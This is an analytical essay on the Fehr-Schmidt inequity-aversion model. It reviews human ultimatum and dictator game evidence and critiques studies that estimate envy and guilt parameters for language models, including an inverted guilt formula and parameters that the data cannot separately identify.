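If the same person plays both games, the dictator gift can rule out some explanations of the ultimatum offer. In *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2018) recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform. As proposers, they divided 40 cents. As dictators, they had 30 cents and decided how much to give to someone who already had 10. Each cent given narrowed the dictator's lead by two cents, so giving nothing implies a β of at most 0.5. Of the 172 people who played the ultimatum game first, 42 offered an equal split there and gave nothing as dictators, as did 42 of the 198 who played the dictator game first. These 84 people were roughly half of those who gave nothing.

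The researchers call this behaviour completely inconsistent and see it as a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's model. That seems too strong, since the selfish proposer in the example behaves the same way once the believed chance at $4 falls to 0.80. They also rule out a β of 0.25 because they think such a person would give half as a dictator, but the function predicts that a dictator with a β below 0.5 gives nothing.

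Bellemare and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used their estimates to simulate groups of men without jobs. All the groups mostly offered close to half in the ultimatum game, but young, highly educated men gave the least as dictators. Their fair offers seem to have been strategic, while older and less educated men made fair offers because they disliked inequality. *Actions and Beliefs*, an earlier version of the same study, reports that changes in preferences had a large effect on dictators' choices and a smaller one on ultimatum offers. Ultimatum offers are therefore a weak signal of β even across a whole population.

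The comparison works best with a measure of beliefs. If someone holds the original beliefs in the $10 example, offers $5 in the ultimatum game and gives nothing as a dictator, the offer implies that β is above 0.06 and the dictator gift implies that it is at most 0.5. That is still a wide interval, and if someone gives half in both games, we can conclude only that β is at least 0.5. Combining the two results also assumes that a person has the same β in both games, which the results of Blanco and colleagues give some reason to doubt. The same limits apply to language models that have played both games.

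## What the two parameters stand for in people

Even when a person's choices determine α and β exactly, those choices don't show what the two numbers describe. Someone may refuse $2 out of $10 because they dislike getting less than the proposer, or because they want to punish a proposer who could have made a fairer offer. Language models are usually compared with human averages, so it also matters how economists obtained those averages.

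### The 1999 distribution

The most familiar human figures are the averages of the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, whose round shares they chose without any statistical fitting. To use both parameters at once they also had to decide which α goes with which β. They assumed a perfect correlation, which they called "not fully realistic" but convenient:

| Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|
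| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.315 |

They then asked whether this population would also behave as real people had in four other games. When several proposers compete for one responder, the function predicts that the responder gets everything, whatever the parameters. When five responders compete, one with α = 0 is enough to push the price to zero, and 83 per cent of groups would contain at least one. In the experiment, 71 per cent of players accepted an offer of zero.

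The third game was a public-good game, in which each player decides how much to put into a pool that pays every member a return. Each dollar put in returns less than a dollar to the contributor but more than a dollar to the group. The function predicts almost no cooperation, and 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round. Purely selfish players would have produced much the same results in all three games, so these correct predictions are weak evidence about α and β.

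Only the fourth game distinguishes between the two accounts. It adds a second stage to the public-good game, in which players can pay to reduce each other's earnings. Selfish players would never pay to do this and so would never contribute, but about 80 per cent of people contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61 per cent of groups drawn from their population would contain enough people willing to enforce cooperation.

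That 61 per cent depends on two choices that the ultimatum data don't settle. The first is to set β at 0.6 for the most generous 40 per cent, whose offers show only that it is above 0.5. A contributor in this experiment got back 40 cents per dollar, so the proof requires enforcers with a β of at least 0.6. If their β were 0.55, no group would meet the condition. The second choice is to treat α and β as correlated. If they were unrelated and the shares in the table stayed the same, the figure would drop to about 24 per cent.

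### The dispute over the numbers

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study of why their field needed stricter standards. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt had not derived a distribution from the ultimatum game and then tested it, unchanged, elsewhere. The objection is strong because self-interest is a special case of the function, with α = β = 0, so anyone who picks the parameters after seeing the data will fit the data at least as well as a selfish model does. The simplified population in the later papers on contracts also changed the averages, to 0.8 for α and 0.24 for β.

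Fehr and Schmidt denied that they had ever claimed to estimate anything. They also replied that their critics now accepted the function as no worse than self-interest in the first three games. Binmore and Shaked had complained that the 80 per cent figure in the fourth game came from groups that stayed together, which cooperate more than groups of changing strangers. Fehr and Schmidt answered that the function allows any level of contribution in that game, so lower figures would not contradict it.

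This defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of their reply. Binmore and Shaked prefer the explanation that people bring social norms into the laboratory and the description of the game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt reject this because "a theoretical approach that is consistent with any outcome explains nothing". Their argument is stronger when they compare the ultimatum game with the market with competing proposers. The function predicts offers of at most half in the ultimatum game, and experiments in four countries found relatively equal splits. In the market it predicts offers of the whole pie, and almost everything went to the responder in the same experiments.

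In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that nobody had disputed their facts and that they believed social preferences were real. Both sides therefore agreed that people care about more than money. Binmore and Shaked have the better case on the numbers, and Fehr and Schmidt partly concede it. A comparison that treats 0.85 and 0.315 as measured human averages is mistaken.

### Two decades of estimates

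Researchers have since estimated the parameters properly many times. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles, all based on experiments with real money. Their weighted averages are:

| | Average | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| α (envy, being behind) | 0.467 | 0.302 to 0.642 |
| β (guilt, being ahead) | 0.331 | 0.266 to 0.396 |

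An earlier version from the same year, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, covered 26 articles and gave 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β, so papers that quote either pair may be quoting correctly. In both versions, α, the envy parameter, is the larger of the two. Some of the underlying studies write the function so that envy appears as a negative α, which can mislead readers, but Nunnari and Pozzi allowed for this.

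The average α of 0.467 corresponds to refusing offers below 24 per cent of the pie, but 57 of the 145 estimates of α were zero or negative. In 83 of the 140 pairs, α was no larger than β, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. The correlation between the two parameters across the pairs was only 0.04. Correcting for selective reporting lowers the average α to 0.34 and raises the average β to 0.40, which reverses their order. About 42 per cent of the variation in α was between estimates within the same study and 58 per cent was between studies, with almost none due to sampling error.

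Much depends on the task. Some experiments use games in which the other player also makes decisions, while others ask one person to choose between fixed divisions:

| Task | α, weighted average | α, median estimate | β, weighted average | β, median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with another decision-maker | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| One person's choice | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

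The weighted averages for α convert to thresholds of 31 and 16 per cent of the pie. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in games includes a wish to retaliate, and that competition makes people see each other as opponents. Part of the difference may come from how α is measured. The ultimatum method used by Blanco and colleagues records everyone who accepts all offers as having an α of zero, so it can't produce a negative α, whereas a choice between fixed divisions can.

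Estimates of α also vary with the estimation method. α averaged 0.50 in studies that estimated it for each person and reported the mean, 0.24 in studies that pooled everyone's choices, and 0.05 in studies that sorted people into a few types. The groups of studies also used different tasks, so the gap isn't due to the statistics alone. Estimates did not differ detectably between students and other adults, or between online and in-person experiments. People in southern Europe had a higher β than people in northern Europe or the United States.

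### Refusals depend on what the proposer could have done

α measures more than a dislike of being behind, because the origin of an offer also affects whether people accept it. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment that Sally Blount reported in 1995, in which some responders received an offer that a proposer had chosen and others received one from a random device. Some people refused positive but unequal offers even from the device, where they had nobody to punish. But the lowest offer that responders would accept was significantly higher when a person had chosen the offer.

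Fehr and Schmidt accept that α therefore differs between the two conditions. They write that their function does not explain why the parameters are positive, and that α can stand for a dislike of bad intentions as well as a dislike of inequality. They expected α to stay constant across games in which people choose their own actions. They also cite two studies that found no effect of intentions.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested that expectation with small ultimatum games. The proposer could always offer a split of 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder, and the games differed only in the other available offer:

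| Proposer's alternative (proposer / responder) | Responders who refused 8 / 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 44% |
| 2 / 8 | 27% |
| None (8 / 2 again) | 18% |
| 10 / 0 | 9% |

Accepting 8/2 has a utility of 2 − 6α in every game, so the refusal rate should not change. Yet inferring α from the refusals puts 44 per cent of people above one-third in the first game and 9 per cent in the last. The proposer chose the offer deliberately in both games, so the results also contradict the weaker claim that α stays constant when people choose their own actions. The 18 per cent who refused when the proposer had no choice are the best evidence here for a simple dislike of being behind. With the 1999 population's values of α, 70 per cent of 8/2 offers would have been refused in every game.

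Guilt also depends on the available alternatives. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game by John List in which dictators had $10 and recipients $5. About 70 per cent of dictators gave something, most often the $2.50 that made the two equal. When List also let them take $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. Under the function, adding an option that someone doesn't want can't change their choice among the others. In another experiment, some dictators paid $1 to avoid the game, which left them with less money and the recipient with nothing. The function can't explain that choice with any β below 1.

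### What rival models add

Models of reciprocity make a person's response depend on how the other person has behaved. *Why social preferences matter* defines reciprocity as a response to friendly or hostile actions even when no material gain can follow. Matthew Rabin proposed the first such model in 1993. It predicts that in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, the second player may cooperate even after the first has defected, which almost nobody does. Later versions avoid this prediction.

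Other models add a concern for the total payoff or for whoever gets least. Both are easy to mistake for inequity aversion. In the modified dictator game, a player with no guilt who gains γ units of utility for each dollar paid to either player appears to have some. The same concern lowers the α that a Fehr-Schmidt fit returns:

α′ = (α − γ) / (1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.25 and no envy or guilt, the apparent β of 0.17 therefore comes with an apparent α of −0.17. This may be why so many estimates from one person's choices combine a negative α with a positive β. No set of choices can separate γ from α and β, because the function with γ is the original function rescaled. In two-player games, a concern for the worst-off looks like guilt. A player who gains 0.25 for each dollar paid to the poorer of the two would appear to have a β of 0.2 and an α of zero.

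The following choices tell pure versions of the motives apart:

| Choice | Inequity aversion | Total payoff | Worst-off | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You get 5; the other gets 5 or 8 | 5 | 8 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| You get 10; two others get 6 and 6, or 2 and 10 | Indifferent | Indifferent | 6 and 6 | Indifferent |
| Proposer picks 8/2 over 5/5 | Refuse if α exceeds one-third | Accept | Accept | Refuse if angry enough |
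| Random device picks 8/2 | Refuse if α exceeds one-third | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Another test lets a responder who has less than the proposer pay $1 to reduce the proposer's payoff by $1. The gap stays the same, so inequity aversion gives no reason to pay, but a wish to retaliate does. An ordinary refusal both punishes the proposer and closes the gap, so it can't distinguish the two motives.

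People probably have several of these motives. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 476 utility functions on choices between two divisions of money. The best one had separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt, which could be distinguished because the function also allowed for curvature. Participants valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other person's. The participants were unpaid students, and the researchers fitted the functions to the students' predictions of other people's choices, so the result partly describes what students expect of each other.

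### What to call a human estimate

An α estimated from refusals is a fair summary of how someone responds to offers in that game when the proposer has the same alternatives. It can predict how they would respond to another offer of the same kind.

A parameter measures a stable trait only if each person's estimate stays the same when the task changes, or at least if people keep the same rank order. Average estimates clearly change between tasks, and Blanco and colleagues found that the inequity-aversion function predicted the behaviour of groups better than that of individuals. There is some evidence of a broader disposition. The meta-analysis *Do risk, time and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?* (2026) found that prosocial preferences predicted environmental behaviour, but described the overall link between laboratory preferences and sustainable behaviour as modest.

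The case for calling α a value is even weaker. A person who hates inequality and a person who hates being treated badly can both refuse $2 out of $10 and get the same α. They would choose differently only if a random device had set the $2 offer, which doesn't happen in the ordinary ultimatum game.

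## Published fits to language models

At least three studies have fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to language models and reported both of its parameters, envy and guilt. Two concluded that models have little envy and a good deal of guilt, and the third that most models have more of both than people do. The finding of low envy is mostly sound. The guilt estimates in the first two studies seem to come from a formula that gives the most selfish proposers the highest guilt scores. The third study estimates three numbers from data that can determine only two.

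### The first fit

Ross and colleagues published the first of these fits in 2024. They tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and three sizes of LLaMa 2. Each model played both roles with whole-dollar pies of $2 to $10. In the prompt, the researchers explained the rules and told the model to calculate what each player would get, give its offer or decision, and state a reason. They asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 1.

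Ross and colleagues analysed only the six of nine models that passed a competence test, which required valid payoff calculations in more than 80 per cent of answers. They put each model's refusal threshold into the formula for α and its mean offer into a formula for β. Their human benchmark came from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper, whose figures were assumed rather than measured. They concluded that the models had less envy and more guilt than people, although elsewhere in the paper they say that guilt "generally follows human behavior".

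The conclusion that most models show less envy than people is fairly safe. Whole-dollar offers inflate α, so the true values are probably lower than the published ones. Even with that inflation, a model that accepts any positive offer has an average α of 0.34, against 0.85 for the assumed human population. LLaMa 2 13B was the exception, refusing every offer. Wang and colleagues asked four models for the least they would accept, and all except DeepSeek would take less than people would. Ross and colleagues had changed the wording of the original experiments to make recall less likely, but they say they can't rule out that the models were repeating answers from published studies.

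### The inverted guilt formula

The appendix to the paper gives the formula for guilt as

β = 1 − s_p/P

where s_p/P is the model's mean offer as a share of the pie. Ross and colleagues attribute the method to Blanco and colleagues, whose formula looks the same but uses x, the dictator's point of indifference in the modified dictator game. With an ultimatum offer in place of x, β falls as generosity rises.

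Ross and colleagues plot their β values without printing them. Applying their formula to the mean offers they report gives:

| Proposer | Mean offer | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| LLaMa 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| Typical human proposer | 40% | 0.60 |
| Proposer who offers nothing | 0% | 1.00 |

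By this formula, people have more guilt than any of the six models. Ross and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion only because they calculated their human figure differently. The offers that Araujo and Uhlig collected from other models show the problem more clearly. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent on average, the least of their six models, and the formula would give it a β of 0.92. The smaller Llama model offered 68 per cent and would get a β of 0.32, almost exactly Fehr and Schmidt's human average of 0.315.

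The values also imply odd behavior in the dictator game. Under the function, a player gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. GPT-4, at 0.54, should give half, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 0.49, should give nothing, even though Gemini made the larger offers.

A better formula would not recover β from these data, because an offer close to half fits almost any value of β, depending on what the proposer expects the responder to refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average of 62 per cent doesn't fit the function at all. The differences between models may also come from rounding rather than generosity. With whole-dollar offers, a proposer can't split $3, $5, $7 or $9 equally. One who always offers half, rounded down, averages 45.6 per cent over pies of $2 to $10 and so gets a β of 0.54, the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4 may not have done this, because rounding down would make the average offer vary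 between pies with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and Ross and colleagues report 1 point for GPT-4's consistency across pies. It is hard to reconstruct what they averaged, because they give the number of game settings as 56 in one place and 10 in another, while whole-dollar pies from $2 to $10 make nine.

### Gemma-7B

Corazzini and colleagues used a very similar design to study Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, again with pies of $2 to $10 and 100 repetitions. They reported α = 0.454 and β = 0.542. They also ran versions in which the players were a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, and the average offer stayed between 46 and 48 per cent in every pairing.

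Whole-dollar offers explain most of the α. Corazzini and colleagues put Gemma's acceptance threshold close to $1. A threshold of exactly $1 on every pie gives an average α of 0.34, three-quarters of the published value, even if the model has no envy. A few higher thresholds could account for the rest. For example, a model that requires $2 on the $8, $9 and $10 pies and $1 on the others would have an average α of 0.44. Using midpoints would reduce that average to 0.19.

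Corazzini and colleagues write that the average offer is "employed to estimate β" but don't give the formula. The inverted formula would give 0.542 for a mean offer of 45.8 per cent, which is very close to the offers reported. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down, would have an estimated β of 0.544. Corazzini and colleagues therefore probably used the same formula as Ross and colleagues.

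If so, they interpret β backwards. They say a larger β means a greater willingness to offer substantial amounts, and they describe female proposers, whose β was slightly higher, as more "other-regarding". Under the inverted formula, those proposers made slightly smaller offers.

Corazzini and colleagues also emphasise that β exceeds α in Gemma, which they call an inversion of the typical human pattern. That pattern is less typical than they suggest, since α was no larger than β in most of the human estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected. The comparison within Gemma also provides little information, because α is inflated and β falls as offers rise.

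### A random-utility fit to dictator offers

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, avoided both problems. They estimated guilt from a dictator game, where an offer shouldn't depend on fear of refusal, and they used a random-utility model instead of putting an average into a formula. In their version, the recipient can turn down the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pie. They tested ten models with downloadable weights, from Mistral v0.3 (7 billion parameters) to Meta's much larger Llama 4 Maverick.

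Let p be the share of the pie given away. With α for envy and β for guilt, as elsewhere, the utility of giving p is

v(p) = (1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)

Cook and colleagues print the two letters the other way round, so the α in their table is guilt and their β is envy. They add random noise of size λ to each utility and let the dictator choose among offers in steps of a tenth of the pie. The probability of choosing p is then

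exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ exp(v(q)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the possible offers q. A small λ makes the best offer much more likely than the others, and a large λ makes the choice almost random. The researchers looked for the values of β, α and λ that made each model's actual offers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

The paper's table lists the estimates as natural logarithms, so Mistral v0.3's guilt appears as 0.596, which looks like an ordinary human value but corresponds to a β of 1.81. After conversion, β lies between 1.48 and 3.68 for eight of the nine models with estimates and is only 0.17 for the ninth, Maverick. α lies between 1.10 and 3.30 for all nine. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, so the method couldn't produce estimates for it. This behavior suggests that its β is below 0.5 but doesn't show how far below.

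Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they fitted except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are. Their human benchmarks, also given as logarithms, convert to 0.42 for guilt and 0.49 for envy, which they credit to Nunnari and Pozzi. Nunnari and Pozzi's average for guilt was 0.290 in the earlier version of their meta-analysis and 0.331 in the later one. The 0.42 is close to the earlier version's average for envy, 0.426, so Cook and colleagues may have confused the two parameters because of the swapped letters. The 0.49 matches neither version's average for either parameter. Correcting the guilt benchmark would widen the gap between models and people.

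The guilt estimates are large enough to raise doubts. A dictator with β = 1.81 who keeps a $10 pie has a utility of 10 − 18.1 = −8.1, and would rather both players got nothing. Fehr and Schmidt considered a β of 1 or more very implausible for this reason. No choice in the experiment let a model throw money away, so the estimates can't be based on models doing so.

### Three parameters from two slopes

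These large values arise because the dictator game can't separate the two preferences from the noise. Take the published fit for Mistral v0.3, with β = 1.81, α = 1.66 and λ = 0.337, and compare it with an alternative in which β = 0.89, α = 0.14 and λ = 0.10:

| Share given | Utility, published fit | Utility, alternative fit | How often chosen, relative to half (both fits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.03 | 0.34 | 21% |
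| 40% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 28% |
| 70% | −0.36 | 0.24 | 8% |

The two fits have very different utilities but predict the same choices. The alternative fit combines much weaker inequity aversion with much less choice noise, and the two changes cancel out. More offers in this game could not show which fit is right.

The reason is that the utility function consists of two straight lines that meet at half. Below half, giving away another unit raises utility by 2β − 1. Above half, it lowers utility by 1 + 2α. Choices depend on utility divided by λ, so the likelihood depends on only two quantities:

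(2β − 1)/λ below half, and (1 + 2α)/λ above half

For Mistral v0.3, (2β − 1)/λ is about 7.8 and (2α + 1)/λ is about 12.8. Any values of α, β and λ that keep these two ratios unchanged fit the data equally well, so one can choose almost any λ and set β = (1 + 7.8λ)/2 and α = (12.8λ − 1)/2.

An additional restriction, such as fixing λ in advance, could solve this. The paper's main text describes no such restriction except the use of logarithms, which keeps all three numbers positive. For Mistral v0.3, that rules out any λ below about 0.08, where α would become negative, but allows every value above it. The published estimates are therefore one of infinitely many equally good solutions.

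The published standard errors are mostly small, but they may understate the uncertainty in the estimates. Cook and colleagues calculated them by resampling the offers and refitting the function. If the numerical search started from the same place each time, it may have stopped at similar points even when others fit equally well. Llama 4 Scout's standard error is much larger, and a conventional 95 per cent interval for its β would run from about 0.5 to 14.

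The same problem undermines Cook and colleagues' claim that the function explains the models' behaviour well because λ is "quite small". The offers don't determine λ, and the published values aren't small. With λ = 0.337, the noise added to each option has a standard deviation equal to 43 per cent of the pie.

### What the offers can still determine

Fehr and Schmidt require β to be between 0 and 1 and α to be at least 0. The last two columns show the ranges these limits allow when each model's two slopes are kept fixed. These ranges don't appear in the paper, and they ignore sampling error.

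| Model | Published β | Published α | Published λ | Possible β | Possible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 0.87 to 1 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0 to 0.46 | 0 to 5.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 to 1 | 0 to 0.32 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 0.70 to 1 | 0 to 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.90 to 1 | 0 to 0.12 |
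| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | None | None |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 to 1 | 0 to 0.68 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.48 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.82 to 1 | 0 to 0.27 |

The claim that the models show more guilt than humans still holds for seven of the nine. Their β is at least 0.70, compared with a human average of about 0.33. Even if α could be negative, as it often is in human estimates, β would stay above 0.5 for any model whose most common offer is half.

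The claim about envy does not hold under these limits. Four of those seven models must have *less* envy than the human average of 0.467, and the other three could have more or less. Cook and colleagues single out Maverick as the most envious model, but its offers fit any α from zero to 5.3. A dictator rarely has a reason to give away more than half, so the game was unlikely to measure envy well.

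No values within the limits fit OLMo 2, whose gifts averaged slightly more than half. The limits require gifts above half to become rare at least as quickly as gifts below half, since 1 + 2α can't be less than 1 and 2β − 1 can't be more than 1. OLMo 2's gifts became rare more slowly above half than below it. A negative α, which would mean that utility rises when the other player is ahead, could explain this, as could a β of about 1.5 or more. The function also may not describe this model.

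Choices that vary the money at stake independently of the gap would solve the problem. The modified dictator game provides such choices for estimating β. If a dictator chooses between keeping the pie and an equal split of x each, the logarithm of the odds of keeping it is (P − βP − x)/λ. Raising x by a dollar lowers this by 1/λ, so an experimenter can estimate λ from how steeply the log odds fall as x rises, and β from the value of x at which the dictator is indifferent. Estimating α as well would require similar choices in which the model receives less than the other player.

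### Whether the offers measure guilt

Several language models gave more than people do in dictator games, a difference that can be seen without estimating inequity aversion. People give 28 per cent on average, according to Bin Tareaf, while most of the models that Cook and colleagues fitted usually gave close to half. Wang and colleagues likewise found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did. But several things other than a dislike of being ahead could explain these gifts.

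Some models may have confused the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 per cent was that offers of around 40 to 50 per cent "are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game a refusal leaves the dictator with everything. Even Gemma 3, which gave nothing, described its offer as a bet that the recipient would accept "something rather than nothing". These explanations may not be what produced the offers, but if the models did confuse the two games, the estimates of β would partly reflect the risk of refusal, which the dictator game is supposed to remove.

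*Uncovering the fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafai, 2025) examines whether ChatGPT's equal splits in the dictator game come from inequality aversion, altruism or a focal point, meaning an option, such as half, that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoffs. A fit based on how often a model gives each share can't distinguish these explanations, because all three can make half the most common gift.

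The published parameters also seem to fit the answers to only some of the prompts. Cook and colleagues asked the models to play in the first person, to take the role of "Player A" or to advise that player. According to their regressions, Mistral Small 3.1 gave roughly 19 per cent in the first person, 47 per cent as Player A and 4 per cent as an adviser. These average about 23 per cent, but the model's published parameters imply an average gift of 43 per cent. A fit to all the answers together would have matched the 23 per cent average and put β below 0.5, the cut-off for selfish play.

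### Repeated samples are not subjects

Asking one model a question 100 times samples the same probability distribution repeatedly, so the data differ in structure from those of an experiment with 100 people, even though they look similar. If 50 of 100 people give half as dictators and the other 50 give nothing, they may have different values of β, which one could test by asking each person again. If a language model gives half in 50 of 100 fresh conversations, every conversation still started with the same model, the same prompt and the same probability of giving half, so the split doesn't separate generous subjects from selfish ones.

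Unlike variation among people, the spread of a model's answers reflects randomness in generating text, which the experimenter partly controls through the temperature. When Ross and colleagues set the temperature to zero and asked each question ten times, the variation disappeared.

More samples give a more precise estimate of a model's average answer to one prompt, but they don't show how it would answer a slightly different prompt. Araujo and Uhlig started with 100 repetitions per question and cut them to 50 because the answers hardly varied. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, collected 150 answers per condition, or 3,000 per model in their main design. With samples this large, even small differences become statistically significant, although each comparison still involves only one model. Bin Tareaf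 was more cautious and treated a run of 50 games as the unit of analysis. He ran each changed version of the one-shot games only twice per model and reported the results as descriptive, because two runs can't support a statistical test.

The difference also matters when researchers compare a model's α with a human average. The average summarises many people, including a few with very high values, while the model's α comes from a single threshold. Reporting where the model falls among people would be more informative, for example that it accepts offers which 70 per cent of people refuse.

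Researchers give a model different identities to get something closer to a population. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) varied the names of the proposer and responder and asked for a decision on each offer from $0 to $10. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers equally often regardless of the names, so their simulated responders had no thresholds to compare. Cook and colleagues used 60 detailed personas that specified occupation, age and home town. Differences between personas explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts, but less than 6 per cent in each of the six other models.

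*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used a different model of concern for others and fitted its parameters separately to each of 800 simulated people, all running on Llama-3.3-70B. Of these agents, 29 per cent had one parameter at the upper limit of its permitted range, compared with 5 per cent of people. An estimate at a limit usually means that an even more extreme value would have fitted the choices better, or that the choices didn't determine the parameter. On average, the agents also gave their partner less weight than people did, so high guilt in a dictator game may not extend to other tasks. The agents came from only four pairings of personas, with 200 agents in each, so they were much less varied than 800 people.

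### Which models the fits cover

The published values of α and β describe fairly old models. Ross and colleagues tested systems from the GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 generation, Corazzini and colleagues used Gemma-7B, and the newest models Cook and colleagues tested were Llama 4 and Mistral Small 3.2. Cook and colleagues excluded proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude because other researchers can't run them independently. Abels and colleagues published a more recent structural fit in October 2026. It estimates a dislike of inequality together with concern for others' payoffs and for the environment, and it allows for limited planning and imprecise choice. Its inequality weight belongs to a different utility function, so it isn't directly comparable with α or β.

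Studies of later commercial models report ultimatum offers but no Fehr-Schmidt parameters. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gu's *Is AI Becoming More Human?* reports average offers of 30 to 47 per cent, within the human range, for five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini Pro.

Such offers put some limits on β. DeepSeek-R1, another of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, almost always gave nothing as a dictator, so its β is at most 0.5. But its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, which the inverted formula would turn into a β of 0.95 on the smallest pie, 20 rupees. The chatbots that Gu tested offered less than half on average. If their individual offers were similar to the averages, their β is also at most 0.5, which is lower than that of most of the open models that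 Cook and colleagues fitted.

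## Stake size

Ross et al. and Corazzini et al. estimated their parameters from splits of $10 or less. The Fehr-Schmidt function implies that the same values would hold for thousands of dollars, and whether they do matters for a model that will bargain over a car or a salary.

### Why the parameters should not change

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every amount in the game by ten. The player's own money and the gap between the players both grow tenfold, so

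U(10x_i, 10x_j) = 10 · U(x_i, x_j)

and the order of the options stays the same. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 also refuses $20 out of $100 and $2 million out of $10 million. The proposer's expected utility also grows tenfold at every offer, as long as the chance of acceptance depends only on the share offered. This property is called scale invariance. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, describe it from the responder's side: higher stakes need not reduce refusals if the satisfaction of punishing a low offer grows at least as fast as the value of the money.

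Behaviour can still change with the stake while α and β stay fixed. One cause is random noise that has a fixed size in money. Suppose a responder has α = 0.5, and so prefers to refuse anything below a quarter of the pie, and the noise in a random-utility model has a scale of $1. An offer of $2 out of $10 has a utility of −1, and the responder accepts it 27 per cent of the time. An offer of $20 out of $100 has a utility of −10, and the responder almost never accepts it. For offers of 30 per cent, the same increase in stake raises acceptance from 73 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. At both stakes, the responder is equally likely to accept or refuse an offer of a quarter. But a researcher who looked only at the 30 per cent offers would see refusals almost disappear and might conclude that envy had fallen.

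Larger stakes can also change which offers a proposer expects responders to accept. The selfish proposer in the earlier $10 example offered $4 because they put the chance of acceptance at 0.60 for $3 and 0.85 for $4. With $10,000 to divide, the same proposer might put the chance at 0.80 for an offer of 30 per cent and 0.90 for 40 per cent. Offering 30 per cent then earns the proposer 56 per cent of the pie on average, compared with 54 per cent for offering 40, so the proposer drops to 30 per cent without having become any greedier. Risk aversion pushes offers back up, since a refusal now costs the proposer thousands of dollars.

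Whole-unit offers also produce a stake effect. A proposer who always offers one rupee gives 5 per cent of a 20-rupee pie and 0.05 per cent of a 2,000-rupee pie, which looks like growing selfishness. According to *Does odd or even make a difference* (2016), people also make lower offers, rather than staying close to half, when an odd-sized pie can't be split into two equal parts.

Alternatively, scale invariance may be false. Bellemare and colleagues found that people's dislike of being behind grew more slowly as the gap widened. If so, a tenfold stake makes the money ten times as attractive but the gap less than ten times as unpleasant, so people should refuse offers less often.

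### What larger stakes do to people

The highest stakes relative to income come from villages in north-east India, where Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, had 916 people play for pies of 20 to 20,000 rupees, then about $0.41 to $410. The smallest pie was worth 1.6 hours of local wages and the largest 1,600 hours. Low offers are normally rare, so the researchers added a passage to the instructions. It argued that a responder who wants money should accept anything and that the proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. Offers were low at every stake:

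| Pie (rupees) | Pairs | Mean offer | Mean offer in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 201 | 24.2% | 5 |
| 200 | 124 | 17.4% | 35 |
| 2,000 | 109 | 14.4% | 288 |
| 20,000 | 24 | 12.1% | 2,420 |

The share of the stake offered halved while the sum offered grew 500-fold. Most of the fall came as the stake rose from 20 to 200 rupees, from a trivial sum to a modest one. The change in share at each later step is not statistically significant on its own.

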